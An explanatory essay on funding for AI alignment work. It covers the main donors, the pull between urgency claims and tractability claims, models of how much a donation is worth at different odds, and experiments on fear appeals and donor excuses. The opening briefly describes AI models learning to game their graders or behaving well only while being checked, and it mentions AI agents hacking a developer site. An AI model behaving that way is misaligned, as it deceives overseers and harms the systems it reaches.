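# Urgency and tractability in fundraising for AI alignment

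## The two claims in an alignment appeal

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. This is hard because developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its goals line by line. A model can score well for reasons its developers didn't intend. It may have learned to produce whatever its grader rates highly, or to behave well only while someone is checking. Researchers worry most about systems far more capable than people, because such a system with the wrong aims could cause human extinction or permanently take control from humanity. Alignment is part of a wider field, AI safety, which also includes testing, security and policy, and most published funding figures cover that wider field.

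Most AI alignment work outside the AI companies depends on donations. Fundraisers have to persuade donors that disaster is likely enough to worry about, and that their group can use the money to make it less likely. Either claim is easy enough to argue alone, but arguing one too strongly makes the other hard to believe.

### Who pays

According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving, gave over $400 million, and it plans to give over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient shared the 2025 figure privately, and it is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours' best guess is that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026.

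Coefficient, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a grantmaker whose staff look for projects and decide which ones to fund with other people's money. Most of that money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. AI safety is one of several causes Coefficient funds, along with global health and farm animals. Its total across all causes was over $1 billion in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*) and is on course to reach $2 billion in 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If both plans hold, AI safety will take about half of the 2026 total. Single grants can be large. In November 2025, Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI called in after AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026.

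Other rich individuals also give through Coefficient. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a university centre that studies philanthropy, that donors other than the couple supplied over $200 million of the 2025 total. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which allocated about $34 million in 2025, including about $29 million to AI. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that the amounts came from numerical estimates that Tallinn and a panel of advisers made of how much good extra money would do at each organisation.

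Small donors are the hardest to count because they mostly respond to public appeals, which also reach wealthy readers. In a recent drive, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised just over $1.8 million against a target of $6 million (MIRI, 2025), while Redwood's one grant was twenty times the amount MIRI raised.

The newest money belongs to people who work at AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold 980 million shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). About half the staff pledge shares to charity through a scheme in which the company matches their pledges, three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones. At the closing price on 23 November, the staff pledges and the company's match were together worth about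 $70 billion. Anthropic had also put 5% of its shares, then worth about $74 billion, into its own Public Benefit Fund. The seven co-founders have also pledged 80% of their personal holdings, or $112 billion at the $83 price, but these pledges are not binding, and Anthropic describes them as "voluntary, revocable" in its filing with the US securities regulator.

Very little of this has reached a charity yet. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the co-founders may have to wait until November. No one knows what share will go to AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund may contribute little, because Anthropic means to keep its safety research inside the company and use the fund for other giving, such as help with AI's effects on jobs, according to *How AI giants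 will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). Olson also put the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion, and that foundation has a programme on making society resilient to AI. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the new AI fortunes could add $37 billion or more a year to philanthropy of every kind. Five percent of that would be nearly $2 billion, well above what Coefficient plans to spend on AI safety in 2026.

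All these sums rise and fall with the value of AI companies. Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies now depends on how investors value them. For *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked a handful of informed people how likely a crash was, defined as a fall of about 80% in the leading labs' value within two years. One relayed an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed. Another respondent wondered whether a crash would matter so much, since money for AI safety might be worth far less in that world, presumably because the danger would be further off.

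For now, grantmakers are limited more by staff than by money. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker there would probably distribute more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire that money would usually go unspent for another year. Applicants are therefore competing for grantmakers' time as well as their money.

### The same appeal, written three ways

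The *risk claim* in an appeal is about how likely or how near an AI catastrophe is, and the *tractability claim* is about the group's power to lower that risk. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving uses both in *Project Tailwind*, its 2026 call for founders of new organisations. The front page has the sentence "The world is not ready for transformative AI" and, just below it, about the field's unsolved problems, "You could solve one."

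To see how the two claims pull on each other, take an invented group, the Alder Lab, which wants $2 million to build a test that catches AI systems hiding what they are after. A committed pessimist on the staff drafts this:

> Advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Nobody knows how to prevent it, and we put the chance that anyone works it out in time at one in ten thousand. Please help us raise $2 million for our test.

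A colleague who thinks things are going well drafts this:

> Advanced AI would be very dangerous if nobody were working on it. Luckily several strong teams are, and we are 99% sure that they will solve the problem in time. Please help us raise $2 million for our test.

And this is the version that goes out:

> We think there is about a one in five chance that advanced AI ends in disaster. Our test has a 30% chance of working, and few other people are building one. $2 million pays for two years of work.

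The pessimist makes about as strong a claim about risk as anyone could, but leaves the donor almost nothing to fund. A donor who believes the optimist will probably give to malaria nets instead. Only the last draft offers both a reason to worry and a reason to donate. That doesn't make it the most accurate of the three, and the pessimist may be right.

The two claims are compatible even in their strongest forms. A lab could consistently claim that doom is nearly certain if it closes and that safety is nearly certain if it is funded. This would be an extremely strong appeal if it were true, but few donors would believe it from a small lab asking for $2 million. A group can still insist that the danger is close to certain if it leaves some way out, as MIRI did in 2025 when it called the default outcome "lethal" but added that "the situation is not hopeless".

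Donors also vary in how low a probability will persuade them to give. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the organisation took up AI about ten years ago on the reasoning that "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome". Somebody who multiplies odds by stakes can be persuaded by a risk that most people would ignore. There should still be a *fundable middle*, a range of published odds high enough to make giving seem worthwhile and low enough to make it seem needed, though its edges are blurry.

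### Four probabilities that appeals run together

"One chance in five" and "a 30% chance" in the Alder Lab's appeal are probabilities of different things, and the appeal omits the number a donor most needs. It helps to distinguish four probabilities. The last column of the table extends the example with invented figures.

| Name | What it is | Alder Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe odds | The probability that advanced AI causes a disaster on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of control | 20% |
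| Solution odds | The probability that somebody, anywhere, solves the problem in time | 60% |
| Project odds | The probability that one group reaches its own stated goal | 30% |
| Difference made | How much the chance of a good outcome rises because a particular group gets funded | 0.2 percentage points |

The chance of catastrophe and the chance of solving alignment need not add up to 100%. Suppose that solving alignment would always prevent catastrophe, and that failing to solve it would lead to catastrophe only half the time, because governments might halt development or the systems might turn out to be harmless. If the chance of solving it is 60%, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and the two add up to 80%.

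Project odds are the odds that the lab reaches its own target. If the Alder Lab gets its $2 million, it has a 30% chance of producing a working test. Without the money, it will close. But a working test is far from a solution to alignment, and another team might have built one anyway. If another team would have done so in time in a third of the cases where the lab succeeds, there is a 20% chance that the world has the test because of this lab. If having the test raises solution odds by two percentage points, the expected gain is 20% of two points, or 0.4 points. An unsolved problem ends in catastrophe only half the time, so the grant lowers catastrophe odds by half of that, 0.2 points, from 20.2% to 20%.

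A 1 in 500 chance of preventing a catastrophe might be well worth $2 million. But a hurried reader could easily multiply the two published figures, a 20% risk and a 30% chance of success, and conclude that the lab would remove six percentage points of risk. That estimate would be thirty times too high, even though the appeal reported every number honestly.

A writer can exploit the same ambiguity. A group whose members privately think humanity's chances are dreadful can leave out solution odds and quote project odds for a modest goal, such as publishing a report or finishing a piece of software, which may be 90%. Catastrophe odds are also ambiguous, because some estimates assume that nobody does anything more about the problem, while others account for everyone's future efforts. A writer can quote the higher figure without saying which kind it is.

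### Distortion or selection

*Stated odds* are any of these probabilities as published, which may differ from what their authors privately believe. If donors respond best to figures in the fundable middle, does the need to claim both urgency and tractability push stated odds toward that range?

It could happen in two ways that are hard to tell apart from outside. One is distortion, where a founder who believes the project has a 3% chance of success writes 15%, or someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely calls the risk serious. This can happen without an outright lie, for example if an organization picks the more favorable of two rough estimates or lets the colleague with the more useful number write the appeal. 80,000 Hours warns future grantmakers that applicants might stretch the truth in their proposals.

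Selection could keep the odds stated in appeals within the range that donors will fund, even if nobody shades their estimate. A founder who puts the chance of success at 3% may never start a group, or may start one, state that figure, and be turned down. Somebody who is 97% sure that the problem will be solved has little reason to work on it or ask for money. The groups still publishing appeals are the ones whose sincere odds fell within the fundable range. A few people's sense of a good bet could account for much of this selection, because one funder, Coefficient, is so large (80,000 Hours cites an estimate that it supplied well over half of AI safety funding through 2024).

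Careful people may also arrive at middling odds simply because the problem is hard and the evidence is thin. If so, fundraising would not be needed to explain a cluster of stated odds between 10% and 60%.

Under distortion, a donor needs to correct each figure back toward whichever extreme its author moved it from. Under selection, each figure is what its author believes, but the authors are a poor sample of informed opinion because people with extreme views have dropped out. The remaining authors' figures may still be wrong in a predictable direction. People who overrate a project's chances are more likely to found it than people who underrate them, so sincere estimates of a project's odds could be too high across the field even if nobody adjusted a number to please a donor.

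## Working out what a donation is worth at different odds

Middling odds of catastrophe may raise the most money, but they may not be the odds at which money does the most good. To find out, a donor has to estimate how much difference a grant would make. The simplest method is to multiply the odds of catastrophe by the share of that risk the grant would remove. For the invented Alder Lab, a risk of about 20% times a share of about 1% gives a reduction of about 0.2 percentage points.

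In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) estimated what a whole country should spend by multiplying the risk of extinction by the value of the lives at stake and by how strongly spending reduces the risk. Cautious figures for all three, including a 1% risk, gave about 1.8% of GDP, and a fuller model gave 15.8% a year for a decade. Halving the risk lowered the fuller model's figure to 8.3%, and doubling the risk raised it to 23.2%. Most of the assumptions Jones tried supported spending at least 1% of GDP, which for the United States is more than $310 billion a year, as Gilson (2026) reported for Stanford's business school.

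Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates. That figure is for eliminating the risk entirely, so a donor still has to work out how much of it a particular sum would remove.

The 10 million simulations in Jones drew the size of the risk, the share of it that spending could ever remove and the effectiveness of spending independently. In a third of them, the best amount to spend was nothing, because the risk was tiny or the spending hardly worked. But because the draws were independent, a world with a high risk was, on average, no harder to fix than a world with a low one.

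In real appeals, higher odds of catastrophe tend to go with lower tractability. People who put catastrophe at 90% mostly do so because they think alignment is very hard, in which case $2 million won't reduce the risk much. Suppose a donor thinks two worlds are equally likely. In one, alignment is easy, catastrophe odds are 10%, and a large programme would remove half the risk. In the other, alignment is hard, catastrophe odds are 90%, and the same programme would remove 1% of the risk. The programme would lower the risk by 5 percentage points in the easy world and 0.9 in the hard one, an average of about 3. Multiplying the average risk (50%) by the average share removed (about 25%) would wrongly give nearly 13.

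### If work adds to log-odds

One way to combine the two factors is to measure progress in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is a probability. In log-odds, 50% is 0, 90% is 2.2, 99% is 4.6, 10% is −2.2 and 1% is −4.6. The scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 1% to 2% is a much bigger step than going from 50% to 51%.

Suppose a given amount of good work always adds the same amount to x, the log-odds of solving alignment. The probability of success is p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve called the logistic function. Its slope is p(1−p), so a small increase d in the log-odds raises the probability by about p(1−p) × d.

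The table applies this to a shift of 0.1, which multiplies the odds of success by about 1.1. This assumes that failing to solve alignment always ends in catastrophe. If only half of failures end that way, the gains are half as large.

| Solution odds before | Catastrophe odds before | Share of the risk removed | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 0.9 |
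| 50% | 50% | 5% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 0.9 |
| 99% | 1% | 9.9% | 0.1 |

The gain is still the odds of catastrophe times the share of that risk removed, but the share is now p × 0.1, which shrinks as the risk grows. The share hardly changes at risks of 10% or less, so it is reasonable to estimate the odds and the share separately for the risks of up to 2% in Jones's main simulations. Separate estimates would be a bad guide at a risk of 90%.

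On this model, money does most at middling odds. The same work raises the chance of a solution by 25 times as many percentage points when that chance starts at 50% as when it starts at 1% or 99%. For the Alder Lab's pessimist, who put the odds of a solution at one in ten thousand, the gain is a thousandth of a percentage point. But between 10% and 90%, the gain never drops below about a third of its peak.

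One way to justify treating work as adding to log-odds is to suppose that the field solves alignment once it has done a certain amount of work, and that nobody knows how much is needed. A donation then matters only if the amount needed lies between what the field would have done without the money and what it does with it. If our guesses about the amount needed follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, that short range is most likely to contain it when the field is on course to do about as much work as our best guess. That is also when the field's chance of success is near 50%.

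Other curves peak elsewhere or not at all. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect its data, given the chance that an attack would succeed. In one family of formulas, a given sum of money divides that chance by the same factor however high it is, so the company should spend the most on the most exposed data. In another, data that are almost sure to leak are also extremely expensive to protect. The first dollar then reduces the chance of a breach most when that chance is about 37%, and in one worked case the company should spend nothing if the chance is below about 10% or above about 70%. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses from their model, so those cut-offs should not be applied to AI. Still, both families met the same basic assumptions but led to opposite conclusions about spending on the most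 likely breaches.

In a model built for AI, the peak is higher, at catastrophe odds of about 63%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats danger as a monthly hazard that safety research scales down. If H is the total hazard, catastrophe odds are 1 − e^(−H), and a small proportional cut in H lowers those odds most when H is 1, which corresponds to the 63%. One programme in the paper moves computing power from an AI company's customers to safety research, with extra weight on the early months. It cuts catastrophe odds from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was smaller to begin with. It therefore removes a smaller share of the larger risk (32% against 44%) but more than twice as many percentage points. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents the results as what follows from such judgments rather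 than as estimates.

### If nobody knows how hard the problem is

All of these peaks depend on having some idea of how hard the problem is. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2014) looks at problems where we lack that, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a precise description of human values. In its model, as before, spending D solves the problem completely and spending less achieves nothing, but we can't place D even to within a factor of ten. As a rough test, there should be no amount X for which we are more than 30% confident that D lies between X and 10X.

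Cotton-Barratt suggests assuming that each doubling of total spending is equally likely to be the one that brings success. If success requires a total somewhere between x and y, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is ln(z/x)/ln(y/x).

Suppose solving alignment could cost anything from $1 million to $1 trillion. That range spans six tenfold increases in spending, and each adds about 17 percentage points to the chance of success. Increasing total spending by 1% adds about 0.07 percentage points, whether the current chance is 1%, 50% or 99%.

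But that 1% costs about $11,500 when the odds of a solution are 1%, $10 million when they are 50%, and $8.7 billion when they are 99%. A $2 million gift would add about 1.3 percentage points to a field's chances of success if the field was otherwise going to spend $10 million, and about 0.014 points if it was going to spend $1 billion. On this model, low odds can be a good sign for a donor if they are low because the work has had little funding.

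Alignment is no longer in that position. Suppose $5 billion, the upper end of 80,000 Hours' estimate of all philanthropic giving to AI safety by mid-2026, has already been spent without a solution. The cost of a solution then lies between $5 billion and $1 trillion. Each extra 1% of total spending now adds about 0.19 percentage points to the odds of a solution, again whatever those odds are. If total spending reaches $10 billion before time runs out, the odds are 13%, and $2 million spent on work of average quality adds about 0.004 points. In the invented figures for the Alder Lab, the lab raised the odds by 0.4 points, about a hundred times as much. An unusually good project might manage that, but a donor should ask what makes it so unusual.

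The trillion-dollar ceiling is a guess, but changing it makes little difference. With a ceiling of $100 billion, the same grant would add about 0.007 points, less than twice as much. In a later post, Cotton-Barratt argues that tractability usually matters less than the size of the benefit and how little others have spent, because our guess about the difficulty affects the estimated value only through a logarithm. The two big exceptions are that a problem may be impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, or solvable in principle but far beyond anything we could do soon, like sending people to other stars. Either can bring the value of a donation close to zero.

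Cotton-Barratt treats the flat distribution as a rough approximation. Real beliefs would normally peak in the middle and tail off, but the approximation is seldom wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. It breaks down if part of the job has a known minimum cost, or if a slow but sure method limits how difficult the problem can be. Alignment may also not be a single problem, though Cotton-Barratt has also proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many separate problems.

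The logistic and flat models lead a donor to fairly similar decisions when the odds of a solution are between 10% and 90%, but they differ more outside that range. When the odds are very low, the right model depends on why they are low. If a group puts the odds at 1% because it has a detailed argument that every known approach will fail, the logistic model fits, and another $2 million will do very little. If the group says 1% because the field is small and poorly funded, the flat model is closer, and the money could do a lot.

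### Tiny odds and enormous stakes

Multiplying odds by stakes may make even a thousandth of a percentage point seem like plenty when everyone's life depends on it, but the same reasoning would also justify handing money to a liar. Speyer's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* retells the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands five dollars and warns, with no evidence, that something incredibly bad will happen otherwise. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But if the threatened harm is large enough, a tiny chance that the threat is real outweighs the five dollars, and the mugger can always make the threat bigger.

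US agencies value a life at about $10 million, the figure Jones used, so the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion. A $2 million grant for alignment research would then pay for itself by lowering the odds of extinction by one part in 1.7 billion. Nobody can estimate an effect that small for a research project, and almost any project with a plausible founder could claim a larger one. A donor therefore learns almost nothing from whether a project passes this test. It is more useful to compare the project with others that the same money could fund.

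Small probabilities aren't always suspect. Speyer puts the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey at around one in a hundred million, and wearing a seatbelt is still sensible. But people have counted many crashes and know that seatbelts work. The mugger has no such record, and neither does a lab that promises a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the world.

Speyer adds that the argument applies to hope as well as fear. If humanity's chances really are close to zero, asking people to give because the future could be wonderful is the mugger's trick with a promise in place of the threat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, faced this problem in a post dated 1 April 2022. As *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* quotes it, doubling our chances of survival would only take them "from 0% to 0%". Yudkowsky suggested measuring progress in log-odds, on which a doubling from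 a very low base still counts as a real step. (Given the date, Speyer wasn't sure how seriously to take this.)

Log-odds are a poor guide to where the money should go, though they let an optimist and a pessimist agree that a result is good work while disagreeing about whether it will save anyone. Suppose one plan gives a sure 2% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to leave us with 0.5% or 4%. The second is better because it averages 2.25%, but averaging the log-odds would favour the first. Despite the interest in log-odds, Yudkowsky has declined to take on long-term projects with odds as low as 1 in 2,000.

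### Success that would come anyway

When a problem is very likely to be solved, others might have solved it without the donor's money. Cotton-Barratt points out that extra research funding often only brings an answer forward. If a field is spending R dollars a year when the answer arrives, one more dollar brings the answer forward by 1/R years. At $1 billion a year, about what Coefficient alone plans to spend on AI safety in 2026, a $2 million grant would bring it forward by about seventeen and a half hours.

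For many problems, getting the answer seventeen and a half hours sooner is valuable. Cotton-Barratt tried some round numbers on nuclear fusion: $5 billion of research a year, a benefit of $1 trillion a year, and an even chance of success by the time total spending reaches a hundred times what it has been so far. On those numbers, each extra dollar was worth about $22. With alignment, most of the value lies in having the answer before dangerous systems arrive. If they were equally likely to arrive at any moment in a ten-year period, and the answer was due in the same period, there would be a 1 in 5,000 chance that those seventeen and a half hours made the difference. So a donor who expects the field to solve alignment eventually still has a reason to give, but very little reason if they expect it to succeed years before dangerous systems arrive.

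Other funders may also react to a gift. Cotton-Barratt assumes for simplicity that they don't, but acknowledges that a gift could attract more money or let others give less. If Coefficient would have covered the Alder Lab's $2 million anyway, a private donor who gives first is in effect paying for whatever Coefficient does with the $2 million it saves, rather than for the test described in the appeal. Coefficient's use of the money might be nearly as good, or better.

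### What a donor can rely on under any of these models

A higher risk figure does not always strengthen the case for giving. Raising the probability of catastrophe from 50% to 90% cuts the value of a small improvement by nearly two-thirds in the logistic model and by about a third in Gan's, and leaves it unchanged in Cotton-Barratt's. Only a donor who assumes that a donation removes a fixed share of the risk would see a stronger case for giving. Below 50%, the models disagree more, and a rising risk can be a good reason to give more.

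When the odds are between 10% and 90%, a donor should also spend less time on estimating them exactly than on finding out how much money the work already has and whether the group is any good. Within that range, the odds change the gain by a factor of about three, while total spending could easily differ a hundredfold between a neglected problem and a popular one.

A project can be worth funding even if it is unlikely to work. Suppose one group has a 90% chance of finishing a report that would raise the odds of solving alignment by 0.1 percentage points, and another has a 3% chance of finding a method that would raise them by 10 points. The report is worth 0.09 points on average and the method 0.3, more than three times as much. A funder who backs twenty unrelated projects, each with a 5% chance, has a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, though if all twenty rest on the same mistaken idea,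 they will fail together. Over a few hundred grants, the funder can also check whether about one in twenty of the 5% projects succeeds. Nobody will ever be able to check odds of one in 1.7 billion this way.

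## What experiments show about need, hope and giving

Need and effectiveness are among the usual reasons for giving to any cause. In *A literature review of empirical studies of philanthropy*, Bekkers and Wiepking (2011) sorted people's reasons into eight mechanisms, two of which match the claims in an alignment appeal. Claims about risk are meant to raise awareness of need, and claims about tractability are meant to raise efficacy, the sense that a gift will make a difference. The other six mechanisms are being asked, costs and benefits, altruism, reputation, psychological benefits and values.

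A list like this doesn't show how need and efficacy combine. If their effects add up, a group can make up for a weak tractability claim by making the danger sound worse, but if they multiply, even the most frightening appeal raises nothing unless it offers a way to reduce the danger. Much of the evidence comes from health campaigns, where researchers have been testing fear-based messages since the 1950s.

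### Fear with and without a way out

*Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposed the extended parallel process model, a theory of how people respond to frightening messages. In this theory, if people think the recommended action works and that they can manage it, they try to control the danger by taking that action. If they see no way to reduce the risk, they try to control their fear instead, by denying the risk or putting it out of mind. A frightening message that doesn't explain what to do can therefore backfire, according to a summary of the model by ORAU, a consortium of US universities.

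The draft by the Alder Lab's pessimist leaves readers no way to feel better except by rejecting its message. If Witte is right, it would raise no money and might make some readers harder to persuade when the next alignment group writes to them.

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, looked for this kind of backfiring and didn't find it. They pooled 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 people. The average effect of a fear appeal on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was d = 0.29, where d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. Fear appeals worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, but had no harmful effect without one. Very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening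 ones.

Two years earlier, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had used much stricter criteria, counting only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately, in every combination, and measured behaviour. In the six studies that qualified, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and higher efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (d = 0.71). In the continuing debate, Kok and colleagues later concluded that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published comments on that conclusion, including one co-written by Albarracín, who also worked on the larger meta-analysis.

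Both teams found that fear works better when paired with a workable response, and they mainly disagree about whether fear has any effect without one. Their disagreement affects how badly a fundraiser should expect the pessimist's draft to do. The six studies also suggest that an already frightened audience gains more from hearing about a solution than from hearing more about the danger, though six is a small number of studies.

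Applying either result to alignment has two problems. First, Tannenbaum and colleagues counted a message as having an efficacy statement if it assured people that they could do what it recommended, that doing it would help, or both. Anyone with a bank card can donate, so an alignment appeal only has to persuade people that donating would help, and the pooled result doesn't show how effective that assurance is by itself.

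The second problem is more serious. A researcher can make lung cancer sound deadlier without changing efficacy, the smoker's belief that quitting helps, because the two have very little to do with each other. In alignment, very high estimates of the odds of catastrophe usually rest on a belief that the problem is very hard, so the risk claim also lowers efficacy. Even if Tannenbaum and colleagues are right that a stronger threat doesn't backfire when a message includes nothing about solutions, a message that includes arguments that none exist could do much worse.

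### Sharing a warning and paying to prevent it

Fundraisers also need to know whether fear leads people to act, but research on fear appeals often measures only attitudes and intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, generally found favourable effects on both, but only one article measured behaviour. In that study, a fear appeal on a flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

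The same gap appeared in a much larger experiment on climate change. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries, with a control group that read a literary passage. Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs and the policies they supported, and said whether they would share a fact about diet and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out certain combinations of numbers. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

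Of the eleven messages, the one designed to provoke negative emotions increased willingness to share the most, by 12.1%. But it also appeared to reduce tree planting, which none of the messages increased. A fundraiser who chose between two drafts by counting shares could easily pick the one that raises less money.

The messages that reduced planting also took the longest to get through, so some participants may have run out of time or patience, and the result doesn't show that gloom stops people from acting. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time spent, five of the eleven messages increased planting, though some of the reductions remained. Neither the gloomy message nor the one about effective collective action, probably the closest to a tractability claim, was among the five. Participants' average belief in climate change was about 86 out of 100 at the start, which left little room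 for any message to raise it.

Vlasceanu and colleagues cautioned that their results might not carry over to donations, which require money rather than ten minutes of dull work. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later tournament of the same kind, identified several more effective strategies for moving people to act, although telling people about their own carbon footprint, a strategy environmental agencies favour, had no effect on behaviour.

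### Evidence, odds and excuses

Fundraising letters give a cleaner measure because the result is a sum of money. For *The Effect of Effectiveness*, Karlan and Wood (2017) worked with Freedom from Hunger, a US charity that combines small loans with business and health education. In 2007 and 2008 the charity wrote to people who had given in the previous three years. Some got an insert with a story about someone the charity had helped. Others got the same insert with a different last paragraph, in which the charity explained that researchers had measured the programme scientifically and found that it improved women's business practices and steadied their income. The evidence came from a randomised trial in Peru, in which women who were offered training along with credit had 16% higher profits.

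On average, the evidence changed neither how many people gave nor how much they gave, but larger and smaller past donors reacted in opposite ways. *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment*, a summary by the poverty research centre J-PAL, reports results for 21,643 people. Among those who had previously given $100 or more, people who saw the evidence gave $12.98 more than the comparison group's average of $92.17, a rise of about 14%. Among those who had given less than $100, people who saw the evidence were 1.4 percentage points less likely to give than the comparison group, in which 27.5% gave.

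Karlan and Wood suggest that the larger donors care about results, while many smaller donors give for the "warm glow" of having helped, which an analytical paragraph can spoil. But the evidence also replaced the end of the story, and losing that ending may simply have put the smaller donors off, rather than the statistics themselves.

The letters also included proof that the work had already succeeded, which an alignment group usually can't offer. The Alder Lab has to ask for money based on a forecast. With a 30% chance of success, the money will probably not produce a working test, and a reluctant donor may welcome that as a reason not to give.

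Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, designed an experiment to detect such excuses. For each of 100 Stanford students, Exley first found the donation to the American Red Cross that the student valued as much as $10 in cash, which averaged about $17. The students then chose repeatedly between a sure payment and a lottery with known odds. When both went to the Red Cross, a 5% risk that the donation would fall through lowered the value students put on the lottery by 8%. When the sure payment went to the students instead, the same risk to the Red Cross donation lowered it by 32%.

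The main result comes from only 57 students, because Exley excluded 42 who would not give up $10 even for a $30 donation and one who gave inconsistent answers. The effect was larger when Exley included the 42. Students who were more selfish in choices without risk were more likely to treat risk as an excuse. Exley found the same behaviour in a separate group of 44 students choosing between money for themselves and money for another student, so distrust of charities is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

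Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, repeated the experiment at the University of Pittsburgh, with a local children's hospital as the charity. They found the same excuse, but it had less than half the effect. Across all the odds they tested, having their own money at stake lowered the students' valuation of a risky donation by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 9.8 in the original. They could not reproduce another of Exley's results, that students also become more willing to gamble for themselves when the alternative is a sure donation.

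A group probably won't avoid all this by leaving its odds out, since Marie Claire Villeval and colleagues found in another laboratory experiment that donors use unknown odds as an excuse about as much as known ones.

Raising the stated odds a little probably won't help much either. In Exley's data, the excuse had its largest effect just below certainty. A 5% risk produced a gap of 24 percentage points between the two situations (32% against 8%), but at a 50% risk the gap was only about 10. In Pittsburgh, too, the effect came mainly from donations that were very likely to go through. A lab that raises its project's odds from 30% to 40% may look more promising, but a reluctant donor will still have an excuse unless success is certain, which no alignment group can honestly promise.

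Low odds also put people off less than expected value would justify. Exley's regression results imply that students valued a 5% chance of a payoff at about 15% of a sure one, averaged over all the kinds of choice, and a 95% chance at about 85%. Part of this may be noise, because careless answers about a 5% chance can err much further upward than downward. Still, overvaluing small chances is a standard finding in research on risk, and it suggests that a candid "5%" need not ruin an appeal. Exley tested nothing below 5%, so these results don't show that the same holds for the pessimist's one in ten thousand.

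In these experiments, the value of a gift also kept rising with its chance of success. It did not peak at middling odds, because the students had no reason to think that a donation more likely to succeed was less needed. If the fundable middle has an upper limit, it should come from high odds that the problem will be solved, which none of these experiments varied. The closest evidence is from health behaviour, where Peters and colleagues found that efficacy stops mattering when the threat is low.

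### Small dents in a large problem

Even a successful alignment project would probably remove only a small part of the risk, and people often judge help by the share of a problem it solves. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015), in *Pseudoinefficacy*, describe an earlier experiment in which people were less willing to send clean water that could save 4,500 refugees when the camp held 250,000 people than when it held 11,000. In another, an airport safety measure that would save 98% of 150 lives won more support than one that would save all 150, apparently because people can easily tell that 98% is a lot but find it harder to judge how large 150 lives is. When people compared two programmes side by side, they gave more weight to the number of lives.

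Västfjäll and colleagues tested whether giving also becomes less attractive when there are people the donor can't help. They gave 94 students in Gothenburg 70 kronor each and a letter from Save the Children. Students who read about one child offered an average of 26.5 kronor. Students who read about two children, and learned that their money would go to only one of them, offered 20.2, about a quarter less. It isn't clear whether the donations were real, because the method section mentions coins and an envelope but the discussion calls the donations hypothetical. The second group may also have offered less because they didn't know which child they would be helping.

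Later experiments in the same paper removed that uncertainty, but they measured warm glow instead of money. In an online study of 543 Americans, the warm glow people expected from helping one child averaged about 55 out of 100 when no other child was shown, 51 when there was one other child they couldn't help, and 47 when there were six such children. When donors could help two children, adding a third they couldn't help made no significant difference between groups.

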